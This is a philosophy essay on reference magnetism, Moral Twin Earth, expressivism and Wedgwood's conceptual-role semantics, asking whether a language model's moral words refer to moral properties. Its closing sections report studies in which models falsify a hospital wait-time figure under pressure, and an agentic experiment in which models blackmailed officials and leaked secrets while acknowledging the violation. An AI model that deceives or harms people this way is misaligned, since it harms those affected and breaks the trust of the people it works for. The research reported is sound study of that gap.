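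In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis used elite properties to explain reference, in reply to an argument by Putnam. If an interpretation of our language only has to make our best overall theory of the world true, then countless absurd interpretations are as good as the sensible one. For example, someone could pair every dog with a lamp post, take "Fido" to name Fido's lamp post, and take "barks" to apply to the lamp posts whose dogs bark. "Fido barks" would then be true on exactly the same occasions as before, and with enough care the whole language could be reinterpreted this way. Announcing that "dog" means dogs wouldn't rule this out, because the announcement could be reinterpreted too.

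Lewis agreed that no announcement would help. But he took it as obvious that our words have fairly definite referents, so something other than what we declare must exclude the absurd interpretations. "It takes two to make a reference," he wrote, and he proposed that the other constraint lies in the referent. Dogs have more in common than lamp posts whose dogs bark, so they are more *eligible* to be what a word refers to. In a later passage quoted in Schwarz's *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006), Lewis described the correct interpretations as those that best balance making our theory true against choosing eligible referents. For example, "tiger" refers to tigers and not to animals that look like tigers from a distance.

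Because this is a balance, people can refer to odd properties with some effort. Philosophers made up the colour word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a chosen date and blue otherwise. Lewis points out that he has just referred to grueness by using the word. An interpretation that assigns grueness to someone's ordinary colour word is worse than one that assigns a colour, but only if other things are equal.

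### Breaking a tie and outweighing use

Lewis also applies the idea to a puzzle that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. A student has done many sums, but none with numbers above a certain size. "Quadding" gives the same answers as adding for numbers up to that size, and the answer 5 for larger ones. The student's past sums fit both operations equally well. Lewis thinks the student still means adding by default, because quadding is less elite. The student could mean quadding, but only by saying or thinking something that favoured it.

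In this case eliteness only has to break a tie. Lewis's talk of a balance commits him to the stronger claim that the more elite property can be the referent even when a less elite one fits the use somewhat better. The stronger claim matters for the model that stops calling broken promises wrong when the user broke them. "Wrong unless the user did it" resembles quadding, and before post-training nothing in the model's use favoured it. After post-training it fits the model's use better than wrongness does, so the model's word still refers to wrongness only if the difference in eliteness outweighs the difference in fit. One could consistently accept Lewis's verdict on the student and deny that the model's word still refers to wrongness.

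Lewis compares reference with laws of nature. On his account, a regularity is a law just by belonging to the best system of truths about the world, the one that best combines simplicity with information. Similarly, something is a word's referent just by being what the best interpretation assigns to that word, and eliteness is part of what makes an interpretation best. The view's popular name, reference magnetism, is therefore misleading, since no force is involved in either case. Lewis also rejects the suggestion that human minds merely happen to take an interest in elite properties.

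Magnetism therefore gives no reason to expect a model's moral verdicts to improve. Networks may tend to learn simple patterns, and this could affect what they call wrong. Researchers can study that causal tendency by experiment, but no experiment on the network could detect a reference magnet. If wrongness turned out to be elite, the model would produce the same sentences as it would otherwise, although more of them might be about wrongness.

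### Moral words on Earth and its twin

Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, used magnetism to answer the Moral Twin Earth argument. According to that argument, causal theories give two communities different referents for "right" even though the communities seem to us to disagree. *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth* (Mokriski 2020) describes the proposal that there is a highly elite moral property, which gives us and the twins a shared referent despite the differences in our use.

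Dunaway and McPherson begin by noting that some words keep their referents through large differences in use and others don't. If people in one town call a man tall at 175 centimetres, and people in another wait until 185, their words plausibly apply to different men and neither town has made a mistake. No height in that range is more elite than the others, so use alone determines the cutoff. "Right" seems to be more stable. Dunaway and McPherson's explanation is that some properties, including a moral one, are comparatively easy to refer to. Communities can then use "right" quite differently and still refer to the same property, though at least one of them will often apply the word wrongly.

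A theory like this also has to explain why "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth, and it seems able to. H2O and XYZ are both elite among liquids, but each planet's speakers interact with only one of them, so the local liquid is the better interpretation on each planet. In the Moral Twin Earth case, there is supposed to be only one comparably elite candidate, a property that acts on both planets have.

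Van Roojen's version makes eliteness relative to a discipline. Species are important in biology but not in physics, and in the same way a property might be elite in ethics even if it plays no role in any natural science. This makes it easier to believe that moral properties are elite enough. But something must then determine which discipline a word belongs to before eliteness can help settle what the word refers to. This is easy with people's words, because people argue about what is right in recognisable ways. It could be much harder with a word that a machine coined.

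If "wrong" can refer to a property that fits our use of it imperfectly, then, uncomfortably for moral argument, some of our firm verdicts may be false just because a neater property makes better overall sense of the word. A philosopher who thinks that breaking a promise to a dead friend is wrong might learn that the most elite candidate concerns only harm to the living. She could conclude that she was mistaken about the promise, or that eliteness shouldn't count for so much, as most people do when judging whether a man is tall.

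### Two ways magnetism could bear on a model

Reference magnetism might apply directly to human speech and only indirectly to models. On this *inherited* version, the best interpretation of what people say and do assigns an elite property to "wrong", and a model's "wrong" refers to that property because it continues the human use. Mandelkern and Linzen hold only that a word's history can *largely* determine its reference, so their view leaves room for eliteness to have determined which property people were referring to in that history.

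The *direct* version applies magnetism to the model's own use. An interpreter would take everything the model does with "wrong", or with some other word, and look for the assignment that best balances fit with that use against eliteness. Human use would only help explain how the model acquired its habits. None of the philosophers who apply magnetism to moral words was writing about language models, so both versions extend their views.

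The inherited version would remove one difficulty with training text, since inheritance alone doesn't settle whether a clergyman's "wrong" and a utilitarian's are the same word. If there is one highly elite moral property among the candidate referents, both writers are probably referring to it, and a model that learned from both inherits a single referent. The two countries' models that disagreed about the nurse's lie would also be making claims about the same property, and one claim would be false.

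Eliteness doesn't help with every difficulty about inheritance. Ostertag asked why "water" refers to H2O and not to the oxygen that is always present with it. Oxygen, being an element, is if anything the more elite of the two. It is ruled out because it fits badly with how people use the word, since they don't say that they are breathing water.

For an ordinary chatbot, the inherited and direct versions will usually give the same answer, because the model uses "wrong" much as people do. The direct version matters most when the model's use has drifted from theirs. It then gives some reason to doubt that "wrong" has come to refer to whatever raters dislike, since being disliked by a particular group of contractors is not an elite property. A defender of the inherited version could reply that the human word's referent already rules this out, so the model's own use adds nothing. We need a model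 with no human moral words to inherit to find out what the direct version can do on its own.

### A model that never read a moral word

Suppose a developer removes the moral vocabulary from a corpus before training. This means deleting "good", "wrong", "ought" and "fair", at least in their moral senses, along with "murder", "betray" and "cheat", which condemn an act as well as describing it. The developer also deletes sermons, advice columns and most court reports. Several copies of the resulting model then help run a relief centre after a flood, deciding who gets blankets, beds and places on the buses. In their messages to one another they start to write "tave" beside some plans, and they generally carry out the plans they have marked. Does "tave" refer to the property of being the right thing to do?

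Such a test might not isolate the direct version as well as it seems to. The remaining text still describes people giving up seats on lifeboats, hiding from those they had robbed, and weeping when they met old friends they had abandoned. Human moral judgement shaped this behaviour, and a model could learn much of the pattern of that judgement without reading "wrong". But the copies wouldn't be continuing the use of a human moral *word*, which is the kind of continuity Kripke and Koch rely on. Their new word raises the same "novel reference problem" as "Marion Starlight" does in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*.

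An interpreter needs enough uses of "tave" to work out what it refers to. If the word appears only beside plans that the copies are about to carry out, then "what we are about to do" fits every use. That property is also fairly simple and isn't moral, so eliteness gives no reason to prefer rightness and may even count against it. The interpreter has better evidence if the copies also write that a plan they carried out last night was not tave, or argue over whether it was, or mark as tave a plan that they don't have enough buses to carry out. The copies would then be distinguishing what is tave from what they do, as people distinguish what is right from what people do.

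Schwarz makes a similar point about very small languages. A community might have only the sentences "It's raining", "It's snowing" and "The sun is shining", and still use them to tell one another about the weather. But choosing eligible referents that make their total theory true gives little guidance, because they have hardly any theory. The copies at the relief centre are easier to interpret because they also have most of English. They can write that a plan is tave *because* the children in tent four have no blankets. Every sentence that connects "tave" to words with established referents narrows the range of interpretations.

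### Who or what gets interpreted

Even a large record of use may not be enough, because Lewis began with thought and not with words. The steps in his account are roughly these:

1. A subject has internal states with causal roles. Surroundings cause them, they affect one another, and they cause behaviour.
2. An interpreter assigns contents to those states so that they fit their roles. A state that counts as an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up.
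3. Absurd assignments can also fit, provided that one mistake makes up for another. So the interpreter presumes that the subject's beliefs and desires are reasonable for someone who has lived that life, and that their contents are fairly elite.
4. The subject's words then get their meanings from what the subject believes and wants in communicating with others.

On this account, eliteness bears directly on what a speaker thinks and only indirectly on what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* also puts thought before talk. Schwarz argues that Lewis never held the magnetic theory of words, and that when he seemed to defend it he was strengthening a position for the sake of argument. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* also argues against the orthodox reading of Lewis. The theory of words could be correct whether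 or not he believed it. But on the account he probably did hold, eliteness can't give meaning to the words of something without beliefs or desires, so "tave" would be meaningless however regularly the copies used it.

Some of Lewis's requirements are easy to meet. He thought that mental states were probably brain states, but that their nature did not matter as long as they had the right roles. In the relief centre's system, reports of empty shelves affect states that lead it to order blankets. These states are better candidates for beliefs and intentions than anything in a chatbot that only answers questions, although a critic could say that they are no more like beliefs than the states of a complicated thermostat.

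The presumption of reasonableness is harder to transfer to the copies. Schwarz's example is Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Her behaviour would also fit a desire for a saucer of mud and a belief that ordering soup is the way to get one. We dismiss this interpretation because people don't want saucers of mud. Schwarz notes that eliteness has little to do with it, since mud is about as elite as soup. So we can interpret Mary largely because she is one of us. We have no such background for the copies, and it is unclear what it would be reasonable for them to want when their lives have consisted of training runs and a flood.

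In one way, eliteness is the part of Lewis's theory that transfers best, since it doesn't depend on what people are like. But it would then have to do more to determine what the copies' words refer to than it did for Mary's.

Another obstacle is that meaning may depend on convention. According to Schwarz, Lewis held that a sentence means what it does in a community because its members try to use it only in certain circumstances and expect the same of one another. Several copies of a model might develop a convention about "tave" if they have intentions and expectations at all, but this would be harder for a single model talking to itself. The inherited version of magnetism avoids most of these obstacles, since on Koch's account inheritance doesn't require mental states.

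### A toy calculation

Suppose that the obstacles can be overcome, and that an interpreter has a record of 1,000 uses of "tave". Fit is the proportion of those uses that an interpretation makes true. Complexity is the number of conditions in the definition, and it stands in for lack of eliteness. The score is

score = fit − weight × complexity,

where the weight says how much complexity counts against fit. The numbers are purely illustrative, as are the three candidates:

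- **Welfare:** the plan leaves people best off.
- **Honest welfare:** the plan leaves people best off and deceives no one.
- **House rules:** the plan meets the conditions for honest welfare and four others, about queues, children, night shifts and repeated requests.

| Candidate | Fit | Complexity | Score at weight 0.01 | Score at weight 0.019 | Score at weight 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.88 | 1 | 0.870 | 0.861 | **0.850** |
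| Honest welfare | 0.90 | 2 | 0.880 | **0.862** | 0.840 |
| House rules | 0.97 | 6 | **0.910** | 0.856 | 0.790 |

"Tave" refers to the house rules at a weight of 0.01, to honest welfare at 0.019, and to welfare at 0.03. It refers to honest welfare only between 0.0175 and 0.02, so a tiny change in the weight would change what "tave" refers to, even if the model and its surroundings stayed the same.

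The choice of weight changes how many of the 1,000 uses count as mistakes, from 120 at the highest of these weights to 30 at the lowest. If the copies mark a plan that tells a frightened man a comforting lie, the weight may determine whether they have made a true claim about welfare or a false one about something else.

Nobody has a principled way of choosing the weight. We could calibrate it on words whose referents we are sure of, such as "tiger", and then apply it to "tave", but the weight that suits words for animals may not suit moral words. Calibrating it on human moral words would assume we already know what they refer to, which is the question magnetism was meant to settle. A similar problem arose when a model's training labels fit several properties equally well and someone had to decide how much simplicity should count.

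The complexity figures are no more reliable. If we count the four extra house rules as two, their complexity drops to 4, and then honest welfare doesn't win at any weight. Lewis saw a version of this problem in his account of laws. Any theory becomes very simple if someone coins a single word that applies to things just when the theory is true. He therefore counted only definitions in terms of perfectly elite properties. For "tave", this would mean defining "leaves people best off" in terms of things like charge and mass. Nobody can write that definition, so nobody knows which candidate would be simplest.

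The calculation does show that magnetism can rule out some candidates. The property of making the network's own arithmetic produce the word fits "tave" perfectly, but defining it would require listing the network's settings, of which there may be billions. Even a complexity of 600 would make a perfectly fitting property lose to welfare at any weight above about 0.0002. This matters because philosophers have worried that numbers might be too good a candidate for what words refer to. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák 2021) responds to Williams's argument that in some possible worlds the best interpretation of people's words would make them all about arithmetic. At least for the particular sums inside a network, eliteness gives the sensible answer that "tave" is not about them.

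Two groups of copies can also reproduce Moral Twin Earth on a small scale. Suppose a second relief centre has developed its own house rules, which fit its use of "tave" at 0.97 and have a complexity of 6. Welfare fits that use at only 0.85 and honest welfare at 0.86. At a weight of 0.03, both centres refer to welfare, and when they disagree about a plan at least one of them is mistaken. At 0.022, the original centre's word still refers to welfare, but the second centre's refers to its own rules. Dunaway and McPherson's answer to Horgan and Timmons therefore works only if the moral property is elite enough, and eliteness counts for enough, to outweigh differences in use as large as those between the twins and us.

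### Whether moral properties are elite

Moral properties look like poor reference magnets to a naturalist if eliteness is measured by definition length, as Lewis proposed. Boyd's goodness is a cluster of human needs and whatever holds it together, and a definition of that in terms of charge and mass would be extremely long. But so would a definition of health, and doctors make true and informative generalisations about health. *Knowledge, Eliteness, and Alternative Theories* suggests that the elite properties are those that feature in the generalisations of true theories. If some true moral theory includes informative generalisations about wrongness, then wrongness is elite, and a naturalist can say so without claiming that it is as basic as charge.

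The same chapter argues that there are probably several highly elite moral properties, because people theorise about more than which acts are right. They also ask what the best way for the world to be is, and which principles suit agents with limited knowledge. It presents this as an advantage, since it lets a realist explain why moral words are stable without exaggerating how stable they are. However, if the use of "right" on Earth is closest to one elite property and its use on Moral Twin Earth is closest to another, magnetism could give the two words different referents, and the original problem would return.

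Naturalists who define wrongness by its place in a community's moral outlook, as Elliott and Isserow do, have to be careful about which property they call elite. Lewis distinguishes molecular motion, which plays the role we associate with heat, from the property of having *whatever* plays that role. He calls the second property highly disjunctive, since all sorts of things could have played the role, and he thinks it too unnatural to cause anything. The property of having whatever property fits our moral outlook is unnatural in the same way. The property that actually fits might be more elite, but it may differ between communities, and eliteness would then have to favour one community's property over the others.

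Many moral views are internally coherent, and reflection might lead differently placed people to different ones. *moral twin earth* (2011), a blog post, asks what a naturalist could appeal to in either world to single out one view as true, since we and the twins are on a par in all natural respects. A magnetist will appeal to the properties, not the communities. That is the right kind of answer, but the naturalist still has to explain why one of two properties, both present on both planets, marks a deeper similarity between acts. Merely insisting that it does would not convince anyone who held the other view.

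Non-naturalists, who think moral properties are distinct from anything science studies, can go further and claim that wrongness could be as elite as charge. If wrongness is a basic feature of reality, it needs no long definition in terms of charge and mass. Lewis's framework allows for this, since he describes worlds where spirits, or experiences that physics doesn't cover, have extra natural properties. He didn't think our world was one of them, so a non-naturalist would be borrowing his theory of reference while rejecting his picture of the world.

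But Lewis also had a view about what entitles us to believe in a new elite property. Physicists may posit one, he says, because they can find no satisfactory system of laws without it. Physics does not seem to need wrongness for its laws. A non-naturalist can answer that our best account of everything includes moral truths as well as physical ones, and that a system without wrongness would leave out the moral ones. This persuades only those who already accept the moral truths, and Mackie's complaint that such properties would be very strange still applies.

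Some philosophers also doubt the distinction between elite and other properties. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some regard its popularity as a serious wrong turn in metaphysics. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) explores ways of rebuilding Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, without any perfectly natural properties. Schwarz asks why the real interpretation should be the one with the *most* natural referents, when we could equally well stipulate that it is the one with the second-most natural. The example of the student who hasn't met large numbers partly answers him, since hardly anybody thinks that the student might as well be quadding. But the example supports using eliteness only to break ties.

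### If no moral property is elite

If the premise is false, what "tave" refers to depends on the other candidates. If none is more elite than the rest, the word refers to whichever best fits its use, which is something like the centre's own rules, including their exceptions. Two centres with different habits would then mean different things by it, much as two towns can mean different things by "tall". A centre could still misapply its word occasionally, but it could hardly be wrong about a whole class of cases it had always treated the same way.

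A worse possibility is that the only elite property among the candidate referents of "wrong" isn't a moral one. Pain, for example, probably appears in the true generalisations of biology and psychology. If eliteness counts for a lot, the best interpretation of "wrong" might be "causes pain", even though most speakers think that a painless betrayal is wrong too. An opponent of magnetism could reject the view for this reason. A magnetist could reply that "causes pain" fits our use far too badly to be the best interpretation, but would then need to give eliteness little enough weight to rule out "causes pain" and enough weight to make our word and the twins' word refer to the same property.

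The inherited version would no longer explain how people's "wrong" got a single referent, although models could still inherit whatever the word does refer to. Dunaway and McPherson offer readers who are wary of elite moral properties a fallback, which keeps the structure of their proposal but uses it to explain why moral words merely *seem* so stable. Applied to chatbots, the fallback would imply that a user who reads two models' opposing verdicts on the nurse's lie, and feels sure that one must be mistaken, could be making an understandable error.

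Another approach explains the stability of reference without eliteness. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) derives the stability of "wrong" from two assumptions. The first is that, roughly, the best interpretation of a person is the one that makes most sense of her as someone who responds to reasons. The second is that what counts as a good response depends partly on what is actually right and wrong. This account doesn't need a joint in nature, but it requires more of the speaker than Lewis's theory does. If something produced "wrong" without responding to reasons, an interpreter using this method would have little evidence of what it meant, even if it applied the word to every wrong act.

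Without an elite moral property, there may also be nothing to favour our moral words over the twins'. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what is right in our sense and in theirs, and who understands both words and uses them without mistakes. She still has to decide which word to consult before she acts, and knowing what each refers to doesn't tell her.

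## Whether moral words must guide the speaker's action

A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know exactly what both communities' moral words refer to and still have to decide which to act on. This suggests that moral words do more than pick out properties. Suppose a traveller learns the islanders' word for forbidden food well enough to apply it to the right dishes every time, but eats whatever he likes. His word presumably refers to what theirs does, because he learned it from them. But he condemns nothing when he applies it, and an islander could fairly say that he is only describing their morality. A language model might likewise use "wrong" with the causal history needed for reference, but not as a moral word.

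Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller has missed part of the word's meaning. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least slightly motivated not to do it. Motivational externalists, whose view is unrelated to externalism about reference, think the judgement and the motivation usually go together but don't have to. Moral philosophers mostly assume that words like "good" and "ought" have a practical role as part of their meaning. In *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, Väyrynen (2022) notes that they rarely defend this assumption and argues against even its most promising versions. If the practical role belongs to the judgements people usually make with "wrong" and not to the word itself, a model could use the word with its full meaning without any tendency to act accordingly.

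### Moral judgement as planning

Expressivism gives a stronger reason to tie the word to action. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, describes it as the view that moral thought doesn't represent the world and that a moral sentence gets its meaning from its role in expressing such thought. An expressivist then has to say what moral thought is. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, says that beliefs about what one ought to do are states of planning, or restrictions on such states.

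A woman who believes that she ought to drive her brother to hospital has, roughly, planned to drive him. If she believes only that she ought either to drive him or to call a taxi, she has no definite plan, but she has ruled out doing neither. Her belief that someone else ought to have driven him can be a plan for what to do if she is ever in that person's position. One difficulty is that people often judge that they ought to phone their mothers but make no plan to. An expressivist could reply that they are using "ought" for what others expect of them, but that doesn't sound true of everyone who feels guilty about not phoning.

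*On Thinking How to Live* (2006), a review of the book in which Gibbard set out this theory, describes how he begins with a psychology of thinking and planning that some agents might have, and only later argues that it is ours. The first step doesn't require the agents to be human, so one could ask whether any machine has states that settle what it will do and rule out other courses of action. A program that books flights and changes the booking when a meeting moves is a much better candidate than one that only finishes paragraphs.

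Expressivism allows a sentence to be meaningful even when whatever produced it has no attitudes. A card printed "With deepest sympathy" has a meaning on the shop's shelf, but it doesn't express anyone's sympathy until a customer signs and sends it. By the same reasoning, "Breaking that promise was wrong" would have a meaning in a model's output but would express nobody's attitude until a reader endorsed it. Many expressivists also accept a minimal notion of truth, on which calling a sentence true expresses the same state of mind as the sentence itself. A reader who called the model's verdict true would then herself be condemning the broken promise. She could add that the model's "wrong" refers to wrongness, meaning only that it applies to wrong acts. On this view, it would be a mistake to look for a property that history, training or eliteness had attached to the word.

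### "Ouch"

Cappelen and Dever suggest hearing an expressivist's "Murder is wrong" as a report of disapproval. They start from the simpler case of "ouch", whose only content is its use in expressing pain. Anyone who can express pain can also report it by saying "I am in pain". The two differ in meaning, because the report is false if the speaker isn't in pain, while an actor who says "ouch" on stage hasn't said anything false. Still, a listener who hears each "ouch" as a report will usually understand what is going on.

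This translation fails for a speaker without attitudes. If "Breaking that promise was wrong" is translated as "I disapprove of breaking that promise", then a model that disapproves of nothing speaks falsely whenever it calls an act wrong, even a massacre. The translation therefore can't separate the model's good verdicts from its bad ones. A report on other people's attitudes, such as what most writers or the developer's raters disapprove of, would be a better translation. Cappelen and Dever allow for something like this, since they suggest that we might interpret AI systems through their relations to us even if the systems have no desires. But the reader asked whether the brother had acted wrongly, and a report on the raters' attitudes doesn't answer that question.

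### How a role could fix a referent

Ralph Wedgwood also ties moral words to action, but he thinks they refer to real properties. *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (Sinclair 2017) explains and criticises his theory. The theory starts from the idea that having a concept is being disposed to use it according to certain rules. Wedgwood's main example is the concept of one act being, all things considered, a better thing for me to do than another. One rule defines this concept. Accepting that x is better than y commits me to intending to do x rather than y, if I do either. "Commits" means that if it is rational for me to accept the claim, it is also rational for me to have the intention.

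Wedgwood models his account on logical words. Someone understands "and" by being ready to infer each half of "It's raining and it's cold" from the whole, and the whole from the halves. "And" then contributes to a sentence whatever makes those inferences lead from truths to truths. In the same way, "better" should refer to whatever makes its rule lead from correct judgements to correct intentions. This is the relation that x has to y exactly when it is correct to prefer doing x and a mistake to prefer doing y. Extending the theory to "wrong" would take another rule, perhaps that anyone who accepts that an act is wrong is committed to intending not to do it.

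If the theory is right, it answers the Moral Twin Earth argument:

1. The rule for using a moral word defines the concept that the word expresses.
2. The word refers to whatever makes following that rule correct.
3. We and the twins follow the same rule, since both communities let the word guide what they do.
4. So our word and theirs have the same referent, even if different properties have regulated their use.

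Sinclair presses an objection from Laura and François Schroeter. A woman could settle every choice by tossing a coin, call the winning option "better", and always intend to do it. She would follow Wedgwood's rule perfectly, but her use of the word would not respond to anything about the options. It is hard to believe that her "better" refers to a property that acts really have, and that she is merely very bad at detecting it. The comparison with "and" doesn't help, since hardly anyone thinks "and" stands for a property of things in the world.

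Wedgwood can say that we have independent reasons to think moral words refer to properties, and that the rule only settles which ones. Sinclair replies that if the rule alone fixes the referent, the coin-tosser's case shows that we have no reason to expect a real property. If something else is also needed, it might be a causal connection with the world, in which case the Moral Twin Earth argument applies again. Or it might be something that users of the concept needn't grasp. Then two people could have exactly the same mastery of a concept, though one referred to a property and the other to nothing. Sinclair finds this implausible and concludes that theories like Wedgwood's really support the view that moral judgements are motivating states and not beliefs.

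The last step is less secure than the rest, because externalists about reference accept that speakers who are internally alike can refer to different things. But the objection to the fourth line of the argument stands. A shared rule can explain why we and the twins seem to disagree, even if our words don't share a referent, because we would be recommending incompatible acts.

### Same role, different referent

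Eklund uses the term *normative role* for whatever distinguishes the use of moral and similar words from the use of other words, and asks whether words with the same role must have the same referent. He gives two reasons for doubt. First, leading theories of moral reference use other factors to explain what moral words refer to. Boyd's theory, for example, uses causes. Second, it is mysterious how a word's power to guide action could determine which property the word refers to.

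If a word's action-guiding role doesn't fix its referent, there could be a community whose word "ought*" guides its members just as "ought" guides us, but refers to something else. They would know what they ought* to do as well as we know what we ought to do, and our truism that one ought to do what one ought to do would have an exact counterpart in their language. A review of Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* illustrates this with a villain called Bad Guy, whose motives and actions fit his own community's concepts perfectly. We could criticise him for playing a horrible game if those concepts were only its rules, but they guide him in the same way that ours guide us.

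Even a shared referent might not help. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that letting a word's role in guiding action fix its referent does nothing to support realists who think reality itself favours some acts over others. Eklund adds that some communities may have concepts that don't correspond neatly to ours. They might have nothing quite like "ought" and still have a system for deciding what to do that competes with ours. He also considers the suggestion that choosing which system to go by is a practical decision, not a question of fact. That seems the best description of what the visitor to Moral Twin Earth faces when she already knows all the facts about both words.

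### What would count as a normative role in a model

Neither Wedgwood nor Eklund was writing about language models, so what follows extends their views by comparing a model that only completes text, an assistant that refuses some requests, and an agent that carries out tasks.

A model that only completes text has learned the normative role of "wrong" in the sense that it can predict how people for whom the word has that role will behave. Given "It was wrong to read her letters, so he", the model will predict that he apologised or put them back. The traveller could likewise predict that no islander will touch the eel. But the word doesn't play that role for the model, because all the model does is write the next word.

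An assistant has more options, since it can help or refuse. Suppose it calls reading a partner's messages wrong and then declines to help a user do it. This fits Wedgwood's rule, but the verdict and the refusal may have been trained separately. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some evidence for this in its summary of earlier work on small open models. In those models, a broad grasp of morality formed during pretraining, and post-training added a thin control over refusals that responded only to a narrow part of that grasp, the part concerned with harm. An assistant like this could call a broken promise wrong and show no reluctance to help somebody break one.

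The word "wrong" also has a somewhat different role for people than it has in the assistant's refusals. For people, it guides what they do, whom they blame and what they feel guilty about, whereas for the assistant it mainly guides what to help others with. So even if words with the same role always shared a referent, that principle might not cover the assistant's word. The assistant would be more like Eklund's communities that have no neat counterpart to "ought".

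An agent can follow Wedgwood's rule or break it. The invented word "tave", which copies of a model used to mark plans at a relief centre, does well by this standard even though it has no human history. If marking a plan as tave leads the copies to carry it out, the word has something like the normative role of "the thing to do". If they mark plans only after deciding on them, it just records their decisions. A chatbot's "wrong" has centuries of human history but perhaps no normative role. Koch's theory therefore favours the chatbot's word, while Wedgwood's favours "tave".

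Agents that say an act is wrong and then do it are the hardest to classify, because people do this too. Someone who knows that he shouldn't drive home after four drinks, and drives, still means what everyone else means by "shouldn't". Wedgwood's rule concerns what it would be rational to intend, so occasional failures don't show that a person lacks the concept. It would count against him if judging an act wrong never made him any less likely to do it.

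### A study of judgement and action

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether small open models act on their own moral judgements, using 248 scenarios in which there is pressure to do the wrong thing. In one, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The emergency room's average wait was thirty-eight minutes. The state pays a bonus if the average is under thirty, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on that bonus. She can enter the true figure, enter twenty-nine, or ask for an extension.

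The model saw each scenario in two separate calls. One call described Dana and asked which option she should choose, and why. The other told the model that it was Dana and asked for a letter. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Overall, the same model mostly took the option it had judged against in 19% of the scenarios counted. The figure was 10% when the researcher removed the pressure and left the options unchanged, and 58% when an instruction ordered the model to do the wrong thing. The count covers only scenarios in which the model was at least sometimes tempted, so the 19% isn't an estimate of how often it misbehaves in general. The effect of the pressure is also uncertain. Measured by the model's majority choice, the margin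 of error for the effect just reaches zero. A finer measure, based on the probabilities the model gave each option, puts the effect at about 5 percentage points and clearly above zero.

Comparing models is more useful for the question about reference. Meta and Ai2 each post-trained a model from the same pretrained Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's model acted against its own judgement, while Ai2's Tulu 3 showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed none either. If a moral word has to guide action, "wrong" might be a moral word when Tulu 3 uses it but not when Meta's model does, though both learned the word from the same text. That seems mistaken, since the two models discuss broken promises in much the same way. It is more natural to say that Meta's model is less consistent, as we would if one of two sisters with the same upbringing acted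 against her own judgement.

Agreement between a model's judgements and its choices doesn't show that the judgements guide the choices, because both might copy what people tend to say and do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these possibilities. It asks a model whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and "Do you report?" If the third answer followed the second whenever the first two differed, the model would be predicting behaviour rather than acting on a verdict. Reblitz-Richardson's two calls were also separate, so the model hadn't just written its verdict when it acted. A more direct test would be to have the model state a verdict, argue it out of that verdict, and see whether its choice changed too.

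Larger systems have acted against verdicts they had just reached. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment that placed models from several developers in an imaginary company, where they could send emails and read confidential information. Models from every developer behaved maliciously in some cases, for example by blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors, although such models score well on ordinary tests of moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson notes that in reports of this kind, models acknowledged the ethical violation in their reasoning and went ahead.

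But some evidence suggests that moral reasoning affects what a model does. When Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama model reason about the stakes before choosing, they made the wrong choice less often than after a non-moral writing task of the same length, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. It isn't clear, though, that the models were thinking about what was right. In other scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm somebody who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule. It moved the Llama model towards contacting the person who gave approvals, but the effect was only about a seventh as large as in the first scenarios. The models' choices may have been influenced more by whether an action was "against the rules" than by whether it was "wrong".

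### Lu's three conditions

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when an AI would have an ethics of its own, as opposed to one that its designers imposed. He proposes three conditions:

- **Moral reasoning:** the AI can work out which moral principles it should follow, and doesn't only apply given ones or produce acceptable verdicts.
- **Moral intentionality:** it intends to do what is right and avoid what is wrong, on the basis of principles it has reached by its own reasoning.
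- **Moral reflection:** it can criticise its own moral framework and revise it when it finds inconsistencies.

The conditions concern what a system can do, so they don't require consciousness or feelings. Lu compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people attributed its success to brute calculation and rules its designers had supplied. AlphaGo found moves that professional Go players then studied and adopted, and Lu thinks it is hard to deny that the program has some insight into the game. Similarly, an AI with its own ethics would reach moral principles that nobody had given it, and people might learn from them.

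Lu claims that current language models fail all three conditions because their moral verdicts come from predicting the next word, their refusals come from constraints developers imposed, and feedback teaches them to earn rewards rather than to revise a moral framework.

The remark about prediction is a weak argument, because it describes how models work, while Lu's conditions concern what they can do. He grants that AlphaGo picks whichever move it calculates is most likely to win, and credits it with insight anyway. Evidence about behaviour supports him better. Of the 208 scenarios in Reblitz-Richardson's four main groups, OLMo-3's judgement was unstable in 74, meaning its repeated answers to the same question didn't settle on its original choice. A model that had worked out its principles ought to be steadier than that. But OLMo-3 is a small model, so the result is only weak evidence about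 the largest ones.

The evidence on intentionality is mixed. Lu could point out that the choice of post-training recipe decided whether a model acted on its judgement, and that reasoning pushed models towards a written rule even when the rule hurt someone. Both results fit a system that follows imposed standards. But having imposed standards can't be enough to disqualify a system, since parents impose most of a child's standards and the child may later act on them as her own. Lu needs evidence that models can't make a principle their own in this way. The results for Tulu 3 and Qwen2.5 don't provide it, because a model that does what it judges right might be following its own principle or only its training.

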